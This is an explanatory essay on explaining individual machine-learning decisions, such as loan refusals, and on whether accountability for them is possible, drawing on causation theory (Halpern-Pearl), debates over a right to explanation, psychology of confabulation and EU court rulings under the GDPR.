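# Explaining individual decisions made by machine-learning systems, and whether accountability for them is possible

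## What counts as explaining a machine's decision, and what does accountability ask for?

Lenders, employers and public agencies use machine learning to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or a benefit. These learned systems behave according to parameters fitted to data, not rules that a person wrote. Someone refused by such a system may want an explanation of the individual outcome, the system's output in their own case, rather than of how the system behaves in general. They may also want accountability, a relation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to others who can question it, judge it and impose consequences.

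The field that builds explanations for learned systems is called explainable AI, or XAI. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and complained that most XAI work relied instead on researchers' own intuitions about what a good explanation is. Much of the vocabulary below comes from the older literature Miller surveyed.

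### From data to a decision

A lender wants to predict whether an applicant will repay, using features it can observe, such as income, debts and the length of a credit history. Developers collect records of past borrowers, including whether each of them repaid. They choose a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training objective, which measures how far the formula's predictions fall from the recorded outcomes. An optimisation procedure then repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce that measure. After training, the parameters stay fixed. For each new applicant, the program feeds the features into the formula to get a score, usually an estimated probability of repayment, and compares the score with a threshold.

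In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) write the last step of a loan decision as a rule to approve if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the fitted model, x̃ is the set of feature values the lender has on file, and τ is the threshold. They compare the actual decision with two standards. A decision is "normatively correct" if it matches whether the applicant would repay, which is the fact the lender cares about. It is "epistemically correct" if it matches the decision that the true probability of repayment, given the applicant's true features, would warrant at the same threshold. The two standards can require different decisions even when nobody is at fault, because features never fully determine who will repay. The actual decision can also fail the epistemic standard because the model estimates the probability badly or the file contains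 wrong data.

Suppose, as a running example, that a lender's records consist of three yes-or-no facts about each applicant: sufficient income, low debt and a long credit history. Training produces a formula that adds 2 for each fact that holds, subtracts 3, and converts the total into a probability with the standard logistic function. An applicant with none of the facts scores 0.05, with one 0.27, with two 0.73 and with all three 0.95. The threshold is 0.5, so the lender approves applicants with at least two of the facts. It refuses Ana, who has sufficient income but neither low debt nor a long history, and Ben, who has none of the three.

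The "two out of three" rule results from the fitted weights and the threshold. Nobody at this lender wrote it, in the fairly narrow sense that nobody chose the mapping from features to score. People did choose the records, the outcome to predict, the training objective and the threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues treat setting the threshold as an ethical choice about how much risk of wrong decisions to accept. The choice of outcome can do a lot of damage on its own. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, recall a known case in which health costs turned out to be a poor stand-in for health needs.

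A rule that nobody wrote can still be readable. Ana's lender uses a logistic regression, which *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) counts among the interpretable models, since a person with some training can follow the formula. Large neural networks pass their inputs through many layers of nonlinear transformations, so a reader can learn very little from the fitted numbers.

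### Four answers to "Why did you turn me down?"

One way to explain a decision is to name the inputs that made the difference, which for Ana are her debt and her short history. Counterfactual explanations do this by stating what change to the inputs would have changed the outcome, and feature attributions do it by giving each input a number for its share in the output.

Another answer describes how the computation ran. Ana's case takes one line: 2 minus 3 is −1, which converts to 0.27, which is below 0.5. A large network's case takes a very long list of arithmetic steps. As Miller warns, extracting a causal chain like this and showing it to someone does not yet explain anything to them.

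Another kind of answer refers to training. A long credit history counts for 2 points because long histories were associated with repayment among past borrowers, and a weight near 2 lowered the training objective. This reason falls between two senses of "why" that Miller reports from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Planets are round because of physics and chemistry, which answers "how come?", while ball bearings are round because a designer wanted them round, which answers "what for?". No designer intended the weight's value, but the training procedure selected it for what it does. The philosopher David Lewis describes a similar case in *Causal Explanation*. When he says we have lungs because they keep us alive, he means that lungs came from whatever process produces life-sustaining organs.

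The last answer is a justification, which gives reasons why the decision was right or permissible. It might cite the lender's loss rates, the lawfulness of the three criteria, or their fairness. Miller notes that a justification need not describe the actual decision process. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) divides the two slightly differently, treating an explanation (the main factors behind a decision) as part of the decision's justification. Górski wants justification to come first. He borrows a distinction from work on scientific discovery and judicial reasoning, between the context of discovery (how someone arrived at a conclusion) and the context of justification (the argument that supports it). In his view, technical explanations of credit scores mostly tell consumers how the score was reached, often in a form they cannot use, and a lender that supplies only those explanations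 complies with the law only formally.

This fourfold division is provisional. Miller surveys several alternatives, including Aristotle's four causes and the vision scientist David Marr's three levels for understanding a computation. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that no such taxonomy is universally accepted and that neural networks blur the line between an algorithm and its implementation.

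The division matters because only the three causal answers can be faithful or unfaithful. A faithful explanation matches what actually produced the output. If the lender told Ana that her job looked insecure, it might be citing a respectable ground for refusing a loan, but nothing in the computation corresponds to it. Lewis puts misinformation first in his list of the ways an explanation can go wrong, and adds that it comes in degrees. Miller suggests that when the aim is to win a person's trust, persuading them that a decision is correct could sometimes matter more than conveying its true cause. Lewis would disagree, because he sees no merit in itself in telling people what they hope to hear. Lewis seems right when someone will plan or litigate based on the answer, since Ana may spend a year finding a steadier job and be no closer to a loan.

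### Why this rather than that

According to Lewis, to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The causes of a car crash include the icy road, the bald tyre and the drunk driver, but also the building of the road and the birth of the driver's grandmother. Nobody could convey an event's whole causal history, so every explanation is partial and someone has to choose what to include.

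One way to choose which causes to give is to contrast what happened with an alternative. Lewis asks why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, and answers that Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends and good philosophy would have been the wrong answer, because it would also have figured in the history of a trip to any of the other cities. Miller, using the philosopher Peter Lipton's terms, calls the event that happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil, and reports that people usually want one or two causes that separate fact from foil rather than a complete cause.

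The answer depends on the foil. Ana may be asking why the lender refused her rather than approving her, why it approved her neighbour but not her, or why it refused her this year after approving her last year. The lender can answer only the first question without information about another person or another date. If the neighbour also has high debt, Ana's debt is a good answer to the first question but doesn't help with the second.

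Not everyone accepts that all why-questions are contrastive. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that people sometimes just want an unbroken causal story, typically out of curiosity. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben's view that older theories of explanation can handle contrast anyway, which would make the turn to contrastive explanation interesting but unnecessary. This dispute matters little for a refused applicant, because the foil is usually obvious. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) points out that the difference between a contrastive and a counterfactual explanation also blurs when the decision is yes-or-no. Asking "why no rather than yes?" comes close to asking what would have produced a yes.

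### What caused Ben's refusal?

Under the law's simple but-for test, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Ana would have had two facts, and therefore her loan, if she had also had either low debt or a long history, so the test counts both missing facts as causes of her refusal. Ben had none of the three facts, and adding any one would still have left him short of the two he needed. The test therefore identifies no cause for his refusal, although it plainly had some.

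Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause, meaning the cause of one particular event, that copes with such cases. It describes a situation with variables and with equations that fix how each variable depends on the others. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, boil the idea down: A is a cause of B if A passes the but-for test once some suitable true facts stay fixed. As Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, sets it out, the definition has three conditions:

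1. The candidate cause and the outcome both actually occurred.
2. If the candidate had been different, while certain other variables stayed at chosen values, the outcome would not have occurred.
3. The candidate contains nothing superfluous: no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

There are three versions, which differ in the "chosen values" they allow in the second condition. The original (2001) and updated (2005) versions allow other variables to be set to values they did not actually have, subject to some safeguards. The modified version (2015) allows them to be held only at their actual values.

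The two older versions let us suppose that Ben's debt had been low. He would then get the loan if his income were sufficient and be refused if it were not, so his insufficient income is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is each of the other two missing facts. The modified version does not allow this supposition, because Ben's debt was in fact high. It requires a set of facts that would change the decision if they were changed together. Changing any two of the missing facts would get Ben the loan, but changing only one would not, so each pair is a cause and each missing fact is only part of a cause.

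Halpern says he knows no convincing way to show that one definition is right; the most anyone can show is that it is useful. For Ben, the modified version is arguably more useful, since a bare list of three causes could suggest that fixing one of them would help. Giving each cause a number can correct that impression. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility, which Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, gives as 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the fact in question. If a candidate wins 11–0, five votes must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six voters in the majority scores 1.

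| | Ana (income only) | Ben (none of the three) |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test, one fact at a time | High debt and short history each pass | Nothing passes |
| Original and updated definitions | High debt and short history are each a cause | Each of the three missing facts is a cause |
| Modified definition | High debt and short history are each a cause | Each pair of missing facts is a cause |
| Degree of responsibility of each missing fact | 1 | 1/2 |

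"Responsibility" here measures the causal weight of a fact and does not imply fault. Chockler and Halpern have a separate measure, the degree of blame, which averages responsibility over the situations an agent considered possible, given what it knew. If ten marksmen fire at someone and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which, the one with live bullets has responsibility 1 for the death and the other nine have 0. Each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

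Which facts count as causes also depends on how one models the situation. Suppose the lender's program reads income first, then debt, then history, and stops as soon as two facts are missing. It makes the same decision as before for every possible applicant, but in Ben's case it stops after debt and never reads his history. The case now resembles the standard puzzle that Halpern and Pass discuss, in which Suzy's rock shatters a bottle a moment before Billy's equally accurate rock would have. Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, yet it is the cause, because Billy's rock never hit the bottle and the definition lets us hold that fact fixed. We can likewise hold fixed that the program did not refuse Ben at the history step. Then insufficient income is a cause by itself, high debt is another, and the short history is not part of any cause.

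Two programs that agree on every applicant can therefore differ in what caused Ben's refusal, which limits what methods can find by only varying inputs and watching outputs. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) objects that counterfactual explanations rest on but-for reasoning and so miss both overdetermination (several sufficient causes at once, as with Ben) and preemption (one cause getting in ahead of another, as with Suzy). The objection seems too strong for overdetermination, since a search that can change several inputs together will find Ben's pairs. It holds for preemption, because such a search would identify his credit history as a cause under either program.

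Cases with several causes are common, at least in the laboratory. In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) computed all the minimal causes of neural networks' predictions under the modified definition, and 68.7% of instances in their experiments had more than one. They also let inputs depend on one another, as when high expenses lead to negative cashflow. In a case study on US food assistance, ignoring these dependencies more than doubled the median number of reported causes, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious. Their method needs a correct causal model of the inputs and handles only yes-or-no features. It found every minimal cause within three minutes per instance in models of up to 28 variables. The definition is also not settled. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes two decades of proposals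 and counterexamples, after which some authors favour using several definitions side by side.

### What the explanation is for

Huang and Grote sort explanations by whether they serve recourse, contestation or justification. Recourse is a change a person can make to get a different decision in future. Contestation is a challenge to a past decision as wrong. Justification, as they use the word, concerns whether using the model at all is defensible for everyone it affects, though they note that others think it must give reasons for the particular decision. A person seeking recourse treats the decision as sound and assumes that the advice on what to change is faithful to the model. People contest a decision because they suspect an error, and a lender, for instance, may not want to help them find it.

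Ana's recourse is to pay down her debt. She might also contest the refusal by arguing that the debt on file belongs to somebody else, and if she can prove that, the refusal is overturned. Ben needs two changes to get a loan, and he would still be refused even if he proved that the lender has his debt wrong.

### What accountability asks for

The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or organisation with a formal or informal obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a court, an auditor, a parliament or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential, because without it the actor is only providing information. He also says transparency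 is not enough, because an organisation can publish everything without any particular forum examining it.

In the lending case, the actor is the lender, as deployer (the organisation that puts a system to use), and perhaps also the firm that built the system, but not the program itself. People disagree about whether a learned system's output can always be traced to some person's conduct. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a harm that nobody can fairly be held responsible for.

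Only part of this relationship requires an explanation of the individual decision. Naming the actor, the forum and the obligation doesn't, because all three can be in place before anyone applies for a loan. Whether the account requires one depends on the conduct in question. The lender can use records and reasons that don't mention Ana to account for how it bought and tested the system, set the threshold and kept its files accurate. To account for refusing Ana, it has to say what made the difference in her case. Questioning divides the same way, but a forum that doubts the lender's answer about Ana also needs some way to check it, such as rerunning her application with altered inputs.

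Judgement depends on the norm that the forum applies. If the norm is that files must be accurate, or that error rates must stay below some ceiling, the forum can check the file or the statistics. A norm against using certain grounds is more demanding, because the verdict can depend on which causal test the forum uses. Suppose the law forbade lenders to consider credit history. Ben's lender could truthfully reply that his short history made no difference, since he would have been refused even without it. But if the program read that history, the older versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition count it as a cause of the refusal, and the modified version counts it as part of a cause. To find out whether the program read it, the forum needs to know how the computation ran.

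Once the forum has reached a judgement, it can impose most consequences, such as a fine or an order to change the system, without further explanation. Compensation is an exception when its amount depends on whether the applicant would otherwise have received the loan. If the lender had ignored credit history and required only one of the two remaining facts, Ana would have received her loan and Ben would not.

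## Is anyone owed an explanation, when people often cannot explain their own decisions?

A forum may need to know why the lender refused Ana a loan, but it is less clear that the lender owes Ana herself an explanation, especially since a human loan officer might not have given her an accurate one.

### Planning and speaking up

In *The Right to Explanation*, Kate Vredenburgh (2022) gives an influential argument that institutions owe people explanations. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, she treats a right as a limit on a decision-maker's discretion. To establish a right to explanation, she has to show that the limit protects an important and widespread interest that is under threat, that it does so better than the alternatives would, and that nobody could reasonably reject it because of the burdens it imposes.

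The interest she has in mind is "informed self-advocacy", a cluster of abilities that people use at different times. Before an institution settles on a rule, people may want a say in it. Once the rule exists, they need to plan around it, and if a decision goes against them, they need to be able to get mistakes and unfairness corrected. Planning partly depends on correction, because it makes little sense for Ana to spend a year paying off her debt if the lender might record the repayment wrongly and never fix the record.

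Vredenburgh limits the argument to hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, including private ones that distribute goods such as credit and work. People at the top of such institutions can use their power arbitrarily, and even when they mean well, they know little about the interests of those below them. One of her examples is a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to evaluate schoolteachers. Its results helped determine whom to fire, and the teachers could find nobody to explain them. She applies the argument equally to institutions that don't use algorithms, such as the court in Kafka's *The Trial*.

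Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer the objection that people need only evidence of wrongdoing, which is easier to provide than an explanation. In 2012 and 2013 Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs, all of which he was qualified for, and got none. Each application included a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and complained to the federal regulator, but most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family. Someone who learns that she was rejected for a job because of her credit score probably doesn't know that employers use the score as a proxy for trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful proxy. To contest the decision, she needs to know why the employer thinks the score is relevant.

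Vredenburgh would require institutions to provide less than the phrase "right to explanation" suggests. To plan, people should get the relevant rules and some general facts about what leads people to satisfy them. To have a say and to correct mistakes, they should get the rules and the main reasons in favour of them. Neither requirement includes the causal history of a particular decision. Ana's lender would have to tell her that it approves applicants with two of the three facts and why it thinks those facts matter, but not what the program did with her file.

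This modesty is deliberate, because explanations detailed and personal enough to help each applicant would burden institutions, while simple ones might help nobody. Vredenburgh thinks that high-level rules are often enough. For example, the Australian government used a program that spread welfare claimants' yearly income evenly across fortnights, and it sent mistaken debt notices to people whose work was seasonal or irregular. Once campaigners had publicised the method, claimants could correct mistakes without learning why the program had issued their own notice. For people who cannot use the rules unaided, she proposes free experts, modelled on welfare caseworkers, who would also notice patterns across many clients. She adds that existing legal duties suggest that institutions can bear this burden. American lenders, for example, must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, as *Data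 Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes.

The rules of a large neural network may be too complex to state except approximately. Vredenburgh tolerates some inaccuracy where a system distributes benefits, such as job opportunities. Where it distributes serious harms or things to which people are entitled, she would rule out procedures that give people no chance to learn how to comply. An approximate rule is useful for contesting decisions. Suppose Ana's lender kept publishing its two-out-of-three rule but switched to a network that followed it for 95 applicants in 100. If the network refused an applicant with two of the three facts, she could hold the lender to its published rule, even though the rule did not explain her refusal. Using the rule to plan would be riskier, since an applicant could pay off her debt to meet it and still be refused.

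### Too much to ask, or the wrong thing to ask for

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts Vredenburgh's framing but doubts that anyone can meet the demand for explanation. If a mortgage lender refuses you and truthfully says that your lack of a long loan history made the difference, you might still wonder whether long histories count because they indicate responsible borrowing or because they correlate with wealth. The second reason would be less fair and could entrench inequality. So you need to know why loan history counts to judge whether the lender treated you fairly.

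Taylor finds two obstacles to supplying an explanation. First, it is uncertain whether anyone can reliably identify which of a complex system's inputs made a difference. Second, a learned system has no reasons of its own, so people are left looking for reasons in the engineer, the company or even society at large. Institutions that overcame both obstacles would face far more scrutiny than bank managers or actuaries ever did. Taylor does not treat this last point as decisive, but thinks a right that requires overhauling banking, medicine and policing needs a very strong case.

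The worry about missing reasons seems answerable, because a lender can say why it chose the features, the outcome to predict and the threshold. If the lender used loan history only because the training procedure gave it a large weight, it can say that too, and the applicant will learn something relevant to fairness. Taylor replies that companies usually keep such reasons secret, but this looks more like an argument for a duty to disclose them than against one. The burden also depends on what the right requires, and a lender with a written credit policy already has most of what Vredenburgh asks for.

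Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, go further and argue that in most cases no such right exists. They consider explanations of particular bureaucratic decisions, explanations that public justification might require, and higher-level explanations of whole systems. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to obtain or not the best way to secure what people want from it. They concede that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but hold that such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. However, an applicant probably couldn't know whether hers was one of the rare cases without first getting the explanation, so rarity alone is a weak reason to deny the right.

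Taylor proposes judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to object, whatever produced the pattern. This approach works for harms that show up in statistics, but it would not help Ana if the lender had somebody else's debt on her file, because one bad record does not visibly change the approval rates. Taylor admits it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can protect individual autonomy, and Huang and Grote complain that approaches of this kind ignore individuals' agency.

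Other critics doubt that people could use the explanations they received. According to Huang and Grote, Thomas Grote and Norbert Paulo argue that interpreting a model explanation correctly takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the domain, which laypeople can't be expected to have. Grote and Paulo prefer something like the regulation of medicine, where independent institutions establish that a product is safe. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) had already objected that a right to explanation puts the main burden of challenging bad decisions on individuals, few of whom had ever used their existing right to request their data. Both objections are strong against giving Ana a chart of feature attributions with no further help, but weaker against Vredenburgh's proposal, which includes the experts, although paying for them makes the right more expensive. How much explanations help people challenge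 decisions in practice is a separate, empirical question.

### Other grounds

Some philosophers agree that decision-makers owe people something but doubt that self-advocacy is the reason, or the whole reason. Cordasco and Véliz (2026, *Journal of Business Ethics*) argue that an explanation serves self-advocacy only if it tracks the truth and others can check it. In their view, both requirements conflict with making accurate decisions in open-ended settings, where decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go. A publisher choosing between two novels, for example, would probably choose worse if it could use only criteria that it could state and an outsider could verify. They conclude that self-advocacy cannot support a general right to an explanation, and that when people are owed a detailed one, the reason is legality, fairness or trust. Lending is less open-ended than publishing,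 since the lender has a fairly definite outcome in mind.

In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Behrends, Basl and Grant argue from duties of consideration, which concern both the evidence that decision-makers use and how they act on it. A decision-maker can fail someone, for instance, by ignoring available evidence or by using evidence that it is morally wrong to use. If Ana's lender cannot tell whether its system did either, the lender may be failing in a duty to her, even if she never asks for an explanation and could not follow one.

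The philosopher Seth Lazar sees opaque systems as a problem for the exercise of power. As Taylor summarises his argument, those who authorise power must be able to determine that its holders use it legitimately and with proper authority, and this requires explainability. On this view, the explanation is owed to the public as well as to the individual. Huang and Grote cite Samuel Dishaw's *The Right to Justification* (2025) for the view that justifying an algorithmic decision means conveying the reasons for that particular decision. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, start from trust and informed consent instead.

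Evidence that applicants don't use explanations would weaken an argument from self-advocacy. It would weaken Lazar's argument much less, because journalists and regulators can do the checking.

### Asking for a justification instead

Under Górski's 2026 proposal for credit scoring, lenders would have to give consumers the facts of the case, the applicable legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them to the decision, instead of technical output. The explanation would leave out formulas and numerical weights. He draws on European guidelines under which an explanation should cover the categories of data used, why they are relevant, how any profile was built and how it affects the person concerned.

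Górski's model is how courts treat expert evidence. A Polish judge who lacks specialist knowledge can consult an expert but is not bound by the opinion, and a judgment that merely reported the expert's conclusion would be inadequate. Górski thinks a bank that buys scores from an outside agency should be held to at least the same standard. He also cites research, some of it his own, in which lawyers struggled to understand the outputs of standard explanation tools, such as text with the most influential fragments marked. The participants were lawyers rather than loan applicants, but applicants seem unlikely to find the tools easier.

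A 2018 post on the University of Oxford law faculty's blog made an earlier, legal version of this argument. It said that the debate over a right to explanation misses the point, since organisations must in any case show that the correlations they use can legitimately justify their decisions. If a decision turned on someone's ethnic minority status, for example, the organisation would have to show that this was not unlawful discrimination. The proposal is limited because someone first has to find out that the decision was based on ethnicity, which is a causal question. *An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) takes roughly this view, treating explanations as useful for auditing systems but insufficient as a legal foundation for accountability.

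A justification written after a decision can also be reasonable without identifying what caused the decision. Górski suggests that language models, constrained by a layer of logical rules, could draft justifications from the case file and the output of technical tools, though he acknowledges that such models can state falsehoods convincingly. Suppose a corrupted field in Ana's file caused her refusal. A letter citing her high debt would read just as well as it does now, and every sentence in it might be true, but the lender would have justified the refusal without discovering its mistake. Justification can therefore replace the technical language in which lenders now explain decisions, but it must still be based on a faithful explanation of what caused them.

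Robbins (2019) thinks that requiring explanations would make machine learning pointless. He argues that an explanation is useful only if we already know which considerations are acceptable for the decision, and that if we know this, we can program the decision without machine learning. The conclusion does not follow, because Ana's lender can know that income, debt and credit history are all acceptable grounds without knowing how much each should count. It needs the training procedure to set those weights.

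### Would a person have done better?

In 2019 John Zerilli and three co-authors asked whether demands for transparency hold machines to a standard that people do not meet. Huang and Grote still count this worry among the unresolved drawbacks of a right to an explanation. Zerilli and his co-authors favour some right to an explanation, but they object to the demand to see a system's inner workings. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, those reasons explain her decision without any account of her neurons. Judges and officials give the same practical kind of reasons. A rule that demanded more from machines could keep accurate systems out of courts and banks and leave the decisions to people whose thinking is no easier to inspect.

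In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people often don't know why they decided as they did, which makes the objection harder to dismiss. In one study, 52 shoppers were asked to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were in fact identical. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. No one mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when the interviewers suggested it.

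In another study they describe, which is closer to the decisions at issue here, students read the file of a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied details such as her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee during an interview. The students could say fairly accurately how these details had affected their view of her intelligence, but their accounts of how the details had affected their liking for her, or their view of her flexibility, bore almost no relation to the actual effects. People who had not read the file and guessed how such details would affect them gave much the same answers. Nisbett and Wilson inferred that people often explain their judgments by consulting shared theories about what influences people. Those theories are fairly accurate for judgments of intelligence, where most people know what is supposed to count.

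Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested self-explanation more directly in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials the experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of these trials, the experimenter had used sleight of hand to swap in the face they had rejected. Participants noticed the swap at the time in 13% of the manipulated trials, and in no more than 26% even when the researchers counted suspicions voiced later. When they didn't notice, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this effect choice blindness.

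People can also miss reversals of their moral opinions, which they care about more than a choice between strangers' faces. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg surveyed 160 people on moral questions and secretly reversed two of the statements they had rated. About 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of their original position.

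Later critics have drawn narrower conclusions from these results. Ben Newell and David Shanks, in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), suggest that the shoppers may have compared the stockings one after another and favoured the later pair when they saw no difference. Position would then have mattered only because it set the order of inspection, and shoppers who denied that position itself swayed them would have been nearly right. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment, but had a trained interviewer help some participants recall how they had chosen. With this help, participants detected the switch in 80% of cases. People who explain their decisions poorly on the spot may do much better under skilled questioning.

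### What the double standard leaves standing

People can question human decision-makers in other ways too. An applicant can ask a loan officer why a neighbour with the same debt got a loan, and the officer has to point to a difference that both of them would recognise as a reason, or admit to an inconsistency. If the answer is bad enough, a manager can discipline the officer. The applicant and the manager can do this even if the officer's first explanation misstated what caused the decision.

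Giving a reason can also change the person who gives it. Strandberg and colleagues, in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), reversed some of their participants' answers to political questions. Participants corrected only about half of the reversals. A week later their attitudes had shifted towards the altered answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had also given arguments for them. A second experiment with 232 people replicated the result. An officer who tells Ana that high debt was the problem may therefore start refusing people for high debt, even if the explanation was invented. Sending Ana the same explanation does not change a lender's credit model.

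Scale is another reason to hold machines to a higher standard than people. A prejudiced loan officer affects the applicants they handle, but a fault in a model affects every applicant with the relevant features, at every branch and possibly at every lender that buys the same score. However, repetition makes such faults easier to detect statistically, and a single repair can fix them everywhere.

A lender can also test a model in a way it can't test a loan officer. If it has kept the model and Ana's file, it can run the decision again with her debt changed and everything else the same. A loan officer asked to decide again will remember her and may be tired, embarrassed or on guard. Psychologists had to use sleight of hand to catch people misreporting their choices, but a lender can check at least some claims about its model directly. (If a language model explains its own output, that explanation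 needs to be checked separately.) It therefore seems more sensible to weigh how much an explanation would help against the burden of providing it, for people and machines separately, than to aim for equal treatment. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in Taylor's summary, argue that automated systems should meet a higher standard of transparency than people. Vredenburgh holds that the requirements should be at least as strict, since explanations of algorithms are easier to produce.

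The objection still succeeds against the demand that lenders show every applicant the network's arithmetic. Ana does not need it any more than she would need a brain scan of a human loan officer, so a lender does not fail her by leaving it out. A court investigating whether the program used a forbidden ground may need the arithmetic, as Ben's case showed, but that does not entitle every applicant to it.

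Two duties remain. Deployers of systems that people cannot avoid should justify the system as a whole, including its criteria, its target and its error rates. Most of the critics could accept this duty in some form, because experts can examine the justification and it can include evidence about outcomes. Deployers should also explain each seriously adverse outcome by naming the facts that decided it, accurately enough for the person to check the file and decide what to do next. This second duty is more contested and goes beyond what Vredenburgh's argument requires. The best reason for it is that a person's record may contain an ordinary error, which a sound justification of the system would not reveal. When the rule is as simple as two out of three, the lender can meet both duties almost at once, since Ana needs only the rule and a copy of her file to work out why it refused her.

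## What explanation does the law require?

Whether Ana's lender has to explain its refusal depends on where she lives and how much of the decision a person made. European Union law requires the most. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 to organisations that handle people's data, covers this in two articles.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still take such decisions if a contract with the person makes them necessary, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people obtain the data an organisation holds about them and,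 where it takes such decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears in neither article, but it does appear in recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble. Recitals aren't binding by themselves, so lawyers argued for years over whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation.

### When a score counts as a decision

Lenders often buy scores from a credit agency, which makes it unclear who made the decision. One German lender turned down a woman, called OQ in court papers, after the credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms, but would not say which items went into the score or how much each counted, which it regarded as a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

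In OQ's case the EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), held that calculating a score can itself be a decision under Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to include working out the probability that someone will pay. To assess the effect on OQ, it relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

The court was mainly worried about a gap in protection. If the bank were treated as the only decision-maker, SCHUFA would not have to explain anything, and the bank could not explain the score because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA produced it. The ruling closes the gap for scores on which the buyer "draws strongly". If Ana's lender bought its probabilities from an agency and refused everyone below 0.5, it would plainly draw strongly on them. A bank that treated the score as one consideration among ten might not. German courts later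 disagreed about how much a claimant has to prove.

### The ten-euro phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to give a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment. Her attempts to find out why led to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the most important judgment so far on what an explanation must contain.

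By then CK had been in dispute with the agency for years. The Austrian data protection authority had ordered the agency to give her meaningful information, and the agency had challenged the order in court, citing trade secrecy. It lost in 2019. The judges found its explanation insufficient, since it had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had sent CK nothing new.

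When CK challenged the city's decision, a Viennese court appointed an expert to say what information she should get. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check all this, the expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She had good reason to check, because the information the agency had sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

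The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. The organisation must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The court relied on Article 22, which gives people the right to contest an automated decision, and argued that they cannot use this right properly unless they understand the reasons for the decision.

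The court did not adopt the expert's list. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that the Viennese judges could accept a counterfactual explanation, telling CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result. Ana's lender could comply in one sentence, by telling her that either low debt or a long credit history would have got her the loan. An explanation for Ben would have to describe pairs of changes.

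The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, so Ana's lender could not give her job as the reason. The court also held that the agency must explain any difference between the real profile and the result it had given CK. But the court did not give CK a right to everything she would need to verify the explanation herself. She can check the inputs, because Article 15 separately entitles her to a copy of her data. Checking the calculation may require material that the agency wants to keep secret.

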